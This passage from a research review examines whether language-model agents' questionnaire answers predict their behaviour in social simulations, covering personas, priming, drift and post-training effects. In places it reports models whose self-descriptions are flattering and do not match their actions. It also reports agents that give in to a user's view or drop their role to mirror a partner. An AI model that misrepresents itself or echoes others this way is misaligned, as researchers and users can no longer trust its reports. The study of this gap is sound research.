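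When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 across the card game, the honesty test and the conformity test. This average combines intention with attitude and the theory's other scores. Intention alone correlated with behaviour at 0.22 in the card game and 0.47 in the conformity test. The highest correlation, 0.67, was for attitude in the honesty test.

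That average excludes the association test, and including it lowers the figure to 0.25. Kocielnik and colleagues exclude the test because the theory covers deliberate acts, while the test is meant to pick up associations that people don't control. That is a fair reason, but it means the claim that models match people applies to only three of the four tasks.

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about behaviour under the same conditions. The most predictive trait for each of the three tasks had an average correlation of 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

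The comparison favours the newer questions in one respect, because they described one of two policies and a model's answers could therefore be expected to vary from run to run. The Big Five statements were the same every time, and only the settings changed. The Big Five did somewhat better across models, where there are real differences to detect. For example, models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, though such results are fragile with only eleven models.

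### The same questions in a separate conversation

In most simulations, an agent's questionnaire and its later behaviour are in separate prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the questions in one conversation and the task in another. Both conversations used the same settings, but the task conversation didn't include the model's questionnaire answers. This also makes the comparison with people fairer, since people often act long after answering a questionnaire.

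The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last column is for runs in which the model also had a persona.

| Task | Self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Conformity | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
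| Association test | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The link disappeared for conformity but largely remained for honesty. In the card game, it was weak in both conditions, and the drop could be due to chance.

The average correlation for honesty describes few of the models well. With separate conversations, three models (Claude 4.5 Haiku, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B) had correlations of 0.86 or more, while seven had correlations of 0.15 or less. The averaging method gives extra weight to very high correlations, so these three models can raise the average for all eleven.

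Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive link between questionnaire answers and behaviour when the two were tested in separate conversations. Haiku's fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3-235B, which had nearly matched Haiku within a conversation, dropped from 0.72 to −0.14. A researcher who validated an agent in one conversation would have rated Haiku and Qwen about equally and been badly wrong about Qwen. All eleven models are well behind the best of late 2026, and these results can't be used to predict which newer models would behave like Haiku.

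### Personas steadied the answers, not the behaviour

Changing the temperature or the random seed doesn't give a model an identity, so the link might have failed because no stable character connected the two conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues checked this by including the same character description in both conversations. They used 30 short descriptions, chosen to vary in occupation, background and personality.

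With personas, self-reports were more consistent between conversations. Answers in one predicted answers in the other better than before in 75% of the combinations of model and task, and answers became more varied in half of the combinations. But no model that had lacked a link between self-report and behaviour gained a clear one. For honesty, the average link weakened, mainly because it weakened in the three models where it had been very strong.

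*ActTraitBench* (2026) found a similar pattern using its own set of tasks. It gave 14 models personas with target trait levels and measured how far their self-reports and decisions were from those targets. In 12 of the models, decisions were further off than self-reports. Models also didn't overstate every trait, since without personas, nine of the 14 showed more openness in their behaviour than in their self-reports.

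This matters more for social simulation than the results for models without personas. A researcher who checks personas with a questionnaire may see distinct, stable characters and conclude that the personas work, even though the agents would differ much less in their choices.

### A shared cause, or text still in the prompt

Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for a link between self-report and behaviour. The first is that training may leave a model with a stable tendency, such as revising its confidence when it looks at an answer again, that shapes both its questionnaire answers and its behaviour. If so, the link should remain when the questionnaire answers are no longer in the prompt.

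The second possible explanation is priming. A model's output depends on all the text in its prompt, so questions about independent judgement, followed by answers that endorse it, work like a mild instruction to be independent. If priming explains the link, the link should disappear when the questions and answers are removed from the prompt.

The conformity results closely fit a priming explanation. When a model had just answered questions about independent judgement, it almost never gave in to the user's opinion, whatever its settings. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in on about 75% to 100% of dilemmas, up from almost none, but their self-reports did not change to match. Across all the models, self-reports of conformity correlated 0.59 between the two conditions, while behaviour correlated −0.02.

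Another check in the study counts against a real link between stated intention and conformity. Kocielnik and colleagues paired runs that had the same settings but opposite policies, and subtracted one run's scores from the other's to remove the effect of any general habit of giving high or low ratings. If intentions guide behaviour, pairs with a larger difference in intention should also show a larger difference in behaviour. They did in the card game, with a correlation of 0.46, but not in the conformity test, where it was −0.02. So even within one conversation, the strength of a model's stated intention did little to predict how much it would conform, which depended instead on which policy the questions had described.

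The association test is the main evidence for a shared cause, because its link with the questionnaire answers hardly changed when the test and questionnaire were given in separate conversations. The link is negative, however, which Kocielnik and colleagues compare to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. They suggest that safety training has changed what models report more than it has changed the associations they have learned.

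A simpler explanation for the negative correlation is the scoring. A model that always sorted words in the same stereotyped way might rate its intention to sort without bias at 5 and its intention to sort quickly by intuition at 2. Its behaviour would fit the unbiased policy badly and the intuitive policy well, so the higher rating would go with the poorer fit and the correlation would be strongly negative, even though the behaviour never varied. When Kocielnik and colleagues used the raw bias scores in their paired comparison, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.16. It is safer to conclude that most of these models sorted words in a stereotyped way in both conditions, regardless of how they had rated their intentions.

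Similar arithmetic could explain part of the honesty result. If a model's usual behaviour happens to fit the policy it prefers, its 54 runs will show a strong positive link even if it behaves the same way in all of them. Its report and behaviour would still agree, but this should count as one agreement per model rather than 54. Kocielnik and colleagues also call the honesty result provisional, because the paired comparison only works for opposite policies, and giving well-calibrated ratings is not the opposite of keeping ratings stable.

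### Values stated and values acted on

Researchers have compared values, as well as personality, with behaviour. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. They measured stated values with a standard questionnaire in which respondents rated how much each of 40 short portraits of people was like them. To measure values in action, they wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit.

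In one request, a separated parent objects that the other parent is taking their three-year-old to a new partner's house without asking first. The four options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, focus on the child's enjoyment of the day, and appeal to the family's traditions. Each option represents a different value, and a value's score is the share of all choices that express it.

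Ten models from American and Chinese companies and 47 people in the United States took both tests. Stated values correlated with the values behind the choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation compares only ten values, so the difference is far too small to be meaningful. The study is better evidence that people's choices also depart from their stated values. A simulated person would therefore be less realistic if their choices always followed from their stated values.

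The quality of the options may have contributed to both gaps. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the options, and if those for some values read as better advice, both people and models would pick them regardless of their own values. This would fit the 0.99 correlation between the average choices of people and models.

Individual people differed from one another far more than the models did. Correlations between the models' profiles in the dilemmas were all 0.99 or 1.00, while those between people's profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues probably overstate the contrast, because most models answered all 15,000 questions and each person answered only about 110. Fewer answers make a profile noisier, and when people got the same question twice, they gave the same answer only 69% of the time. But noise alone is unlikely to produce correlations as low as −0.79. Since even models from ten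 companies had such similar profiles, using several models in one simulation may add less variety in values than a researcher would hope.

Huang and colleagues then gave four models a value to follow. When asked to pick the option that best expressed the value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Their accuracy fell slightly when they were asked to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell most, by 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance". The drop could also reflect good role-play, since someone who cares deeply about achievement doesn't put it first in every family disagreement.

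These personas changed choices a great deal, whereas the agreeable persona in the earlier experiment barely affected conformity. The reason may be that these personas relate more directly to the choice. A persona that names a value makes one of the four options the obvious answer, but being "supportive" and "compassionate" doesn't settle whether to change one's mind about a moral dilemma when a user disagrees. Similarly, the attribute closest in meaning to a question tended to determine simulated survey respondents' answers. No experiment has yet varied how closely the persona relates to the choice while keeping the task the same, so this explanation remains a guess.

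### What the questionnaires measure

Part of the mismatch may come from how models answer questionnaires. People often give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding, and models show the same pattern. Earlier studies cited by Han and colleagues found that models tend to score unusually high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Han and colleagues found that post-training moves scores further in this direction.

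Flattering answers weaken a questionnaire because they can be untrue, as when a model endorses unbiased sorting but then sorts by stereotype. They also cluster scores at the favourable end of the scale, which makes agents hard to tell apart. When Kocielnik and colleagues used personas, 48% of openness scores were at the very top of the scale.

Models may also have habits of answering, or response biases, that are unrelated to the trait being measured. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models personality and risk questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and compared their responses with those of large samples of people. They conclude that response bias, not the trait, drives most of the models' answers. A questionnaire's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the share of its statements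 for which the trait and the bias would lead to opposite answers.

If a questionnaire has no reverse-scored statements, two models that differ only in how readily they agree can seem to have different personalities.

Personas seem to reduce this problem. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha (maximum 1), which measures how consistent the answers about one trait are after reverse-scoring. With personas, the five traits averaged between 0.79 and 0.86, almost the same as in people. Without personas, extraversion averaged only 0.24, largely because GPT-4o mini gave nearly identical answers in every run. The comparison in which the Big Five predicted nothing used runs without personas, so unreliable scores may explain some of that failure.

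More reliable scores are not necessarily more valid. In their review *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliability (getting consistent results) from validity (measuring what the test is supposed to measure). For models they add construct equivalence, which is whether a word such as "personality" means the same thing for a model as for a person. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, argue that it doesn't. They compared models' answers to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them.

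One response to the gap between self-reports and behaviour is to write questionnaires specifically for models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this hasn't closed the gap so far, citing a study where the two still diverged. It also notes that each study measures the gap in a setting of its own design. The 0.32 for values and the 0.40 for planned behaviour therefore can't be compared directly, and there is no general figure for how far an agent's self-report can be trusted.

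Social simulation requires a questionnaire to have predictive validity, meaning that agents' scores predict what they do, but not construct equivalence, meaning that it measures the same trait in agents as in people. Stable and consistent scores can still fail to predict behaviour. Researchers can test predictive validity only by observing what agents do, preferably in a separate conversation from the questionnaire and in the setting that the simulation will use.

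## Agents in conversation compared with their own survey answers

In most social simulations, agents act mainly by talking to each other, so a useful self-report should predict what an agent says in conversation. Mooney and colleagues tested this by pairing agents and comparing what each one said with its own survey answers, rather than with the behaviour of real people. An agent that says it dislikes sweet drinks, for example, should decline a can of soda from another agent, whatever a real person with the same background would do. An agent that passes such tests is behaviourally coherent. This is a weaker requirement than realism, because an agent could follow its own answers perfectly and still not behave like any real person.

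### From survey to conversation

The study used nine topics at three levels of contentiousness. Taxes, immigration and free healthcare were the most contentious. Electric scooters, pay for student athletes and remote work were in the middle. Spring versus fall, beaches versus mountains, and Coca-Cola versus Pepsi were the least contentious. The study worded each topic as a statement, such as "Beaches are better than mountains."

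The agents had the short demographic personas described earlier. Most personas also included a line that biased the agent for or against the topic, either mildly ("You drink Pepsi") or strongly ("You like Pepsi and abhor Coca-Cola"). An agent's preference was its 1-to-5 rating of the statement, and its openness score was the number of yes answers it gave to the nine questions about being swayed.

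Mooney and colleagues then paired agents with different combinations of preference, openness and push. For the conversation, they gave each agent its persona but not its survey answers, and told the agents to discuss the topic truthfully and respond to each other's points. Another language model, the judge, read up to the last three statements from each agent and scored their agreement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The judge was to give a 3 if both agents gave pros and cons without taking a strong stance. The analysis used the final score.

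In one pair, an agent playing a man in his fifties had answered 1 to the statement about beaches, so it strongly preferred mountains. Its partner, playing a man in his thirties, had answered 5, so it strongly preferred beaches. Both had openness scores of 9. The older man said he would rather be in the mountains because of the crisp air. The younger man replied that he liked both, "but the mountains are where I'm from", and later said mountains were "more my thing". The judge scored the conversation 4, 4, 4 and finally 5.

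Mooney and colleagues present this as open agents converging, but the partner favoured mountains in its first reply, after hearing little more than a remark about the air. Its persona didn't mention the topic, so the only evidence that it preferred beaches was a single survey answer of 5. A tendency to agree with any statement could have produced that answer, and the survey didn't include the reverse statement, that mountains are better than beaches.

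### The six tests

People don't always act on their preferences either, so Mooney and colleagues compared groups of pairs, where individual lapses should matter less. They tested six expectations about human behaviour. The table gives the main figures and how many of the nine models passed each test.

| Test | Expectation | Result | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Pairs agree less when their preferences are further apart | Agreement fell from 3.76 to 1.90 | 5 |
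| Firmness | A strong push raises agreement in like-minded pairs and lowers it in opposed ones | In opposed pairs, it raised agreement by 0.20 | 1 |
| Shared dislike | Pairs agree as much on a dislike as on a liking | 2.6 for a dislike, 4.8 for a liking | 0 |
| Contentiousness | Pairs with the same preference agree equally on any topic | Agreement differed between levels | 0 |
| Openness | More open pairs agree more | Agreement rose with openness | 7 |
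| Stubborn opponents | Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | They agreed most | 1 |

The distance test is the most basic, since a survey answer is of little use if it doesn't predict agreement about the same topic. Four of the nine models failed it because their agreement scores didn't clearly fall as preferences diverged.

The firmness test fits research on attitude strength, which finds that people's firmly held attitudes guide their behaviour better and are harder to change. A model had to show both effects to pass. Opposed agents with strongly worded opinions should have clashed more than other opposed agents, but they agreed slightly more.

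In the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory, two people are in harmony if they both like or both dislike the same thing. The formal test of shared dislike required only that pairs in which both agents had answered 1 agree more than pairs whose answers were 2 and 5, 3 and 5, or 4 and 5, not that they agree as much as pairs with a shared like. No model passed all three comparisons.

The contentiousness test is based on the idea that a topic divides people because they take different positions on it, so two people with the same position on immigration should have no more to argue about than two people who both prefer Pepsi. To pass, a model had to show no statistically detectable difference between the three levels of contentiousness. With enough conversations, even a trivial difference would make a model fail, so the score of zero out of nine doesn't show that the differences were large.

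The last two tests assume that open people are more receptive to other views. In seven models, agreement rose with a pair's combined openness. But among pairs with opposite preferences, where openness should matter most, those with the lowest openness scores agreed most.

The distance and openness tests, which models passed most often, are simple correlations across all the conversations. A researcher who ran only those two would have judged most of the models coherent.

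An earlier version of the study, with seven models, found much less disagreement. Pairs with opposite preferences averaged between 3.5 and 3.7, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Mooney and colleagues calculated that opposed pairs should have averaged about 1.8 if they disagreed as strongly as like-minded agents agreed. The later figure of 1.90 is close to that, so agents in the later version could disagree, and the remaining failures are mostly about which pairs did so. The two versions used different sets of models, which may or may not explain the change.

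### Doubts about the judge and the openness score

The contrast between shared dislikes and shared likes is the largest in the study, but it depends heavily on the judge. In one published conversation, two agents had both given a 1 to the statement that spring is better than fall. One said that fall was the best, and the other complained that spring was muddy and made people sneeze. They clearly agreed, yet the judge gave them a 2 at every step. Two agents who both opposed immigration, one because it had hurt the economy and the other because it took jobs from Americans, got a 2 and then three 1s.

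The judge did not make this error with two agents who had both answered 1 about beaches. They praised the mountains, and their final score was 5. A likely explanation is that agents in the low-scoring pairs rejected the statement with phrases such as "Absolutely not", and the judge misread these as disagreement between the agents. If this error is common, it could explain much of the gap between 2.6 and 4.8, even if the agents followed their survey answers perfectly.

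The same error would affect two other tests. The average of 3.76 for like-minded pairs includes pairs with a shared dislike, so it may be too low, and the true effect of distance may be larger than reported. The contentiousness test also combines all pairs with the same preference. If more pairs shared a dislike at one level of contentiousness than at another, the error alone would make the scores at those levels differ. Human scores for a random sample of conversations could show how often the judge makes this mistake, which a few examples can't show.

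Because the instructions give balanced conversations a 3, two opponents who each list pros and cons score higher than two who flatly contradict each other, who get a 1. Higher scores in the firmness and stubborn-opponent tests could therefore reflect more hedging rather than more agreement. The firmness test also combines topics. Agents without a strong push may rarely take extreme positions on taxes, for example, so the two groups of opposed pairs may have discussed different topics.

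The home-made openness scale weakens both openness tests. Seven of its nine questions describe someone who is easily swayed. The other two ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing with a friend or authority figure, and whether it stands firm on well-researched decisions. A yes to either suggests low openness but counts towards a high openness score.

A consistently stubborn agent would say yes to those two questions and no to the other seven, for a score of 2. A consistently open one would score 7. A score of 0 means the agent said no to every question, including whether it stands firm, and a score of 9 means it said yes to every question. Both agents in the conversation about beaches scored 9, so they claimed both to adapt to the majority and to stand firm against opposition.

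The lowest-scoring pairs in the stubborn-opponent test may therefore not have been the most stubborn. The openness test may have a similar flaw. Agents that say yes to survey questions may also say yes to their partners, and this agreement bias, rather than openness, could explain why seven models passed.

### Missing people and larger models

The study didn't put pairs of people through the same survey, conversation and scoring, so none of the six tests has a human baseline. Some of the expectations behind the tests need less support than others. It's hard to imagine that people with opposite preferences would agree as much as people with the same one, or that two people who dislike spring would disagree about it. But people may well speak more cautiously about immigration than about cola, even to someone who shares their view, and firm opponents may be polite to a stranger. A human comparison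 would show how many of the six tests people pass. It would also help expose errors by the judge, which would appear in the human scores too.

The nine models have at most 12 billion parameters, which limits how far the pass counts generalise. In the earlier version, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all failed the tests of shared dislike and of symmetry between agreement and disagreement, so size didn't help within that narrow range. The conversation study can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would do better, but most of the larger models in the task-based tests by Kocielnik and colleagues had a similar problem.

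### Agents told to be stubborn

Mooney and colleagues inferred an agent's stubbornness from its survey answers, but a researcher can also assign it. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo agents random positions between 0 and 100 and told them to gather in one place. In each round, every agent saw the others' positions and chose where to move. Agents without an assigned personality usually moved to the group's average.

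Most agents that were told "You are an extremely stubborn person, prefer to remain stationary" followed the instruction. A stubborn agent paired with a suggestible one hardly moved, and the suggestible agent moved to its position. Two stubborn agents usually reached a deadlock, although one sometimes yielded slowly. In groups of ten, several stubborn agents could split the group into two clusters.

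In a few runs, however, stubborn agents moved so that the group could gather, and in another, two suggestible agents stayed where they were. Chen and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, meaning that the agents misunderstood their personalities. A simpler explanation for the stubborn agents is that their prompt contained instructions both to stay put and to gather, and they sometimes followed the second. Chen and colleagues present these runs as special cases and do not report how often they occurred.

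The experiment thus mainly shows agents keeping an assigned trait. Unlike a high or low score on a questionnaire, that trait was also an instruction about the exact choice they had to make. Researchers who ask agents in a simulated debate to reach a joint decision create the same conflict between persona and task, and can expect some agents with stubborn personas to give in.

### Agents that changed their answers or nationality

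In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) assigned nationalities to GPT-3.5 agents. Each agent privately answered a question from an international opinion survey, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. The researchers excluded agents whose answers didn't fit the survey results for their country. Groups of five then debated the question or worked towards a joint answer, and each agent answered again in private.

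In debates, 46% of agents that started as the only dissenter changed their answer, and 88% of those adopted the group's answer. But 31% of agents in the four-member majorities also changed their answer, as did 15% of agents in groups that were unanimous from the start. Many of these changes must therefore have a cause other than being outnumbered. The study had no control in which agents answered twice without a discussion.

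Having an ally hardly helped agents keep their original answers. When two agents faced a majority of three, 44% of those in the minority changed their answers. People in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, by contrast, gave in to the majority far less often when even one other person dissented. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that other agents' opinions influence an agent roughly in proportion to how often they appear in its prompt.

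The agent that opened the discussion often voiced a different opinion from the one it had just given privately, even though no one else had spoken and it knew only which nationalities were taking part. This happened more often in groups with more varied opinions. Baltaji and colleagues interpret it as conformity to expected opposition. The agents' answers could also be unstable, since the questions on which agents differ most may be those on which any one agent's answer is most likely to change.

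More rarely, agents lost their assigned identity altogether. In the debate about Ukraine, the Spanish agent began a message with "As the French agent" and argued for admission. The agent that summed up the debate listed a French position and no Spanish one. Such swaps occurred about once in every 200 messages when agents were collaborating. The paper gives the rate for debates as 0.018% in one place and one in 2,000 in another, both much lower than the rate for collaboration.

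The paper's detailed results mostly suggest that instructions to debate make agents more constant, although its abstract states the opposite and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) repeats the abstract's claim. Agents in debates swapped nationality less often, and those that opened a debate changed their opinion less often than those that opened a collaboration. Final opinions that matched neither the agent's own first answer nor anything said in the discussion were also rarer in debates, at 1.1% of final answers against 1.64%.

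Identity failures were much more common in a later study with several companies' models. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different roles and aims, mostly in business transactions. In up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of task, an agent dropped its role and mirrored its partner. Agents built on reasoning models still did this in 32.8% of cases. The problem tended to appear after seven or more turns, so Mooney and colleagues' conversations, with at most five turns per agent, may have been too short to show it.

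### Drift over long conversations

An agent's behaviour can also drift from its persona without a sudden change of role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Later studies checked whether self-reports drift too.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven large language models play people with different levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in a conversation about their working day. After turns 6, 12 and 18, each agent filled in a symptom questionnaire, and three language models that weren't given the persona rated the agent's symptoms from the conversation. Both scores could range from 0 to 36.

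| Persona | Measure | Turn 6 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ADHD | Self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Strong ADHD | Observers | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | Self-report | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Moderate ADHD | Observers | 13.2 | 10.8 |

The agents described themselves the same way throughout the conversations, but their symptoms became less visible. For agents with strong ADHD, the score given by model observers fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 but only 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five psychologists rated 20 separate written accounts of a working day, and their average scores agreed closely with the models' ratings. The model observers agreed less with each other as the conversations went on, so their later ratings are less certain.

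A persona could seem to fade because the conversation has moved to subjects that give it little chance to show. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated students. The observer score for strong ADHD fell by 4.0 points over nine exchanges in open conversations with a friend. It fell by only 0.1 in scripted conversations, where fixed questions kept returning to lectures, group work and homework. The agents could evidently still show the trait when asked about relevant situations. However, repeated questions may also prompt the behaviour they are meant to measure, so the scripted result doesn't show that an agent would stay in character without them.

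A lack of suitable questions doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Without reminders of the persona, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54. Reminders slowed the fall but did not stop it. Only the agent saw them, and its partner's instructions stayed the same, so the agent's own prompt must have partly determined how much of the trait appeared.

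Self-reports can also drift in a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office* and HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models' Big Five scores moved away from the characters' scores and towards the scores of the same models without a persona. Their style and knowledge also became less like the characters'.

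These dialogues were far longer than the ones about ADHD, which may explain why the self-reports changed. The personas may matter too, because a list of symptoms supplies the answers to a symptom questionnaire more directly than a character's name does for a Big Five questionnaire. Even the longest dialogues were well within the amount of text the models could process, so the persona had not been cut off.

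The drift was greater when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character. The user messages were fixed in advance, so the models weren't drifting towards another agent's opinions. If agents with different personas all drift towards the same default, they become both less faithful to their own profiles and more like each other.

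## What training contributes to both failures

Researchers often suspect that post-training causes both failures. If all agents keep some of the same assistant's habits, they will resemble each other, and a model that has learned to describe itself attractively may not have learned to behave that way. Some studies retrain a model and measure what changes, while others only compare models that differ in many ways at once.

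### Questionnaires before and after post-training

In the same study as their behavioural tests, Han and colleagues compared six small base models with their post-trained versions. Each model answered the Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires 27 times, three times for each combination of three neutral opening instructions and three temperatures.

The post-trained models had higher self-reported scores for openness and agreeableness and lower scores for neuroticism. The odds that a model had been post-trained were about 4.4 times as high for each standard deviation increase in openness, and about 2.1 times as high for the same increase in agreeableness, though the agreeableness result was only just significant. Extraversion and conscientiousness showed no clear difference.

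Post-trained models also varied less from run to run on every trait except agreeableness. The size of this drop is unclear. Han and colleagues' introduction puts it at 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, but a figure caption gives 60% to 66%. The two sets may use different measures, since the caption refers to the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle score. A later version of the paper repeats both sets, and the abstract of the ICML 2026 version includes neither.

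Self-descriptions also became more coherent after post-training. In the base models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and agreeableness but had no reliable link to the other three traits. In the post-trained models, self-regulation was linked to all five traits, mostly in the directions found in people.

Part of this could be because base models haven't learned to rate themselves on a questionnaire and so choose numbers partly at random. Random answers average out near the middle of the scale, change from run to run, and weaken the links between traits, so post-training could produce all three results just by teaching a model to fill in a questionnaire. The base models' answers weren't entirely random, since they already showed two of the expected links. Another reason for caution is that Meyer and colleagues found that response bias drives most questionnaire answers, and post-training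 may have changed how readily a model agrees with statements as well as the character it describes.

These models also had no personas, and steadier answers from one character don't show that different characters have become more alike. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) found that models' scores varied more when they played misaligned characters than when they answered as a helpful assistant. Post-training may therefore stabilise the assistant more than the other characters a model can play.

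Because Han and colleagues gave the behavioural tasks only to post-trained models, their results can't show whether training created the mismatch between self-report and behaviour.

### How a taste for familiar text could narrow opinions

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for the loss of variety. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things that are familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate a model's answers share this preference, they will rate a typical answer above an unusual one that is just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. Training would pass this bias on to the model even if the reward, the score that training tries to raise, reflected the raters' judgements perfectly.

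They write the reward for an answer as

reward = quality + α × log(base probability)

The base probability is the probability the model assigned to the answer before post-training, and is used to measure how typical the answer is. Raters reward only quality if α is 0, but also reward typicality if α is positive.

Reinforcement learning looks for the set of probabilities with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The size of the penalty depends on a number, β. This problem has an exact solution, in which the new probabilities are proportional to

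base probability × e^(reward / β)

Substituting the reward turns the typicality term into another power of the base probability, because e^(α × log(p) / β) equals p^(α/β). The new probabilities are then proportional to

(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the original distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β, an exponent greater than 1 whenever α is positive.

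Suppose a base model gives three equally good opinions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by that total gives new probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. The last column of the table shows how often two agents drawn at random would disagree.

| Power | First opinion | Second opinion | Third opinion | Chance that two agents differ |
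|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 36% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

In this example, the raters' slight preference for the more usual of two good answers is enough to make the model underrepresent minority opinions, provided the penalty for diverging from the base model is small. This happens even though the raters have nothing against those opinions.

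Raising probabilities to a power of 3 is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to a third. A higher temperature could therefore undo the effect for one-word answers, but it would not give each agent a stable opinion of its own. This fits the survey experiment in which agents at high temperatures gave different answers when asked twice.

### Tests of the familiarity argument

Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each answer. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from one base model and 0.65 with those from another, both many times larger than the margin of error.

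Part of α may reflect real quality, because the more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised. The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The claim that biased ratings produce a narrower model rests on the derivation rather than on an experiment comparing models trained with and without the bias.

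Verbalized Sampling, the prompt that gives the paper its name, is a more practical test. If training favours the most typical reply, asking for something whose typical reply is a varied list should avoid the problem. The prompt asks for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a probability. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as a direct request did, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Models asked directly to name a US state kept giving answers such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead stated probabilities for the states, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state's name occurs in a large collection of training text. In simulated conversations about donating money, the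 method brought the amounts closer to those that people gave, and the agents more often resisted or changed their minds. More capable models benefited more from the method.

The post-trained models had evidently kept much of the variety that direct requests did not bring out. This agrees with Özkan's finding that a model's stated distribution of opinions is more varied than the answers of separate agents. But the prompt's success is weak evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because asking for several answers could increase variety whatever the cause.

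Verbalized Sampling may work just as well without asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a prompt that only asked for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers within 100 answers under the simpler prompt and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8% respectively. However, this test counts distinct answers, and in a simulated survey each answer must also occur about as often as it does among people.

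### Which kind of training narrows a population

Typicality bias could enter only where training uses people's preferences, so the narrowing would come after supervised fine-tuning. Some evidence supports this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced it. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate model to predict the ratings. After DPO, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, all the answers had essentially the same meaning.

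Supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could start out too uniform or too varied compared with the target data, and that fine-tuning could bring both kinds closer to it. The effect depended on the model and the dataset.

Training examples can also produce sameness directly, even without a general preference for familiar text. Language models writing fiction often name a character Elias and give him a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

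Xiao and colleagues provide a closer test for simulated people. They compared two models with versions given additional supervised fine-tuning on characters. Both starting models had already been post-trained, though they are sometimes mistaken for base models, so the comparison shows the effect of extra persona training rather than of post-training as a whole.

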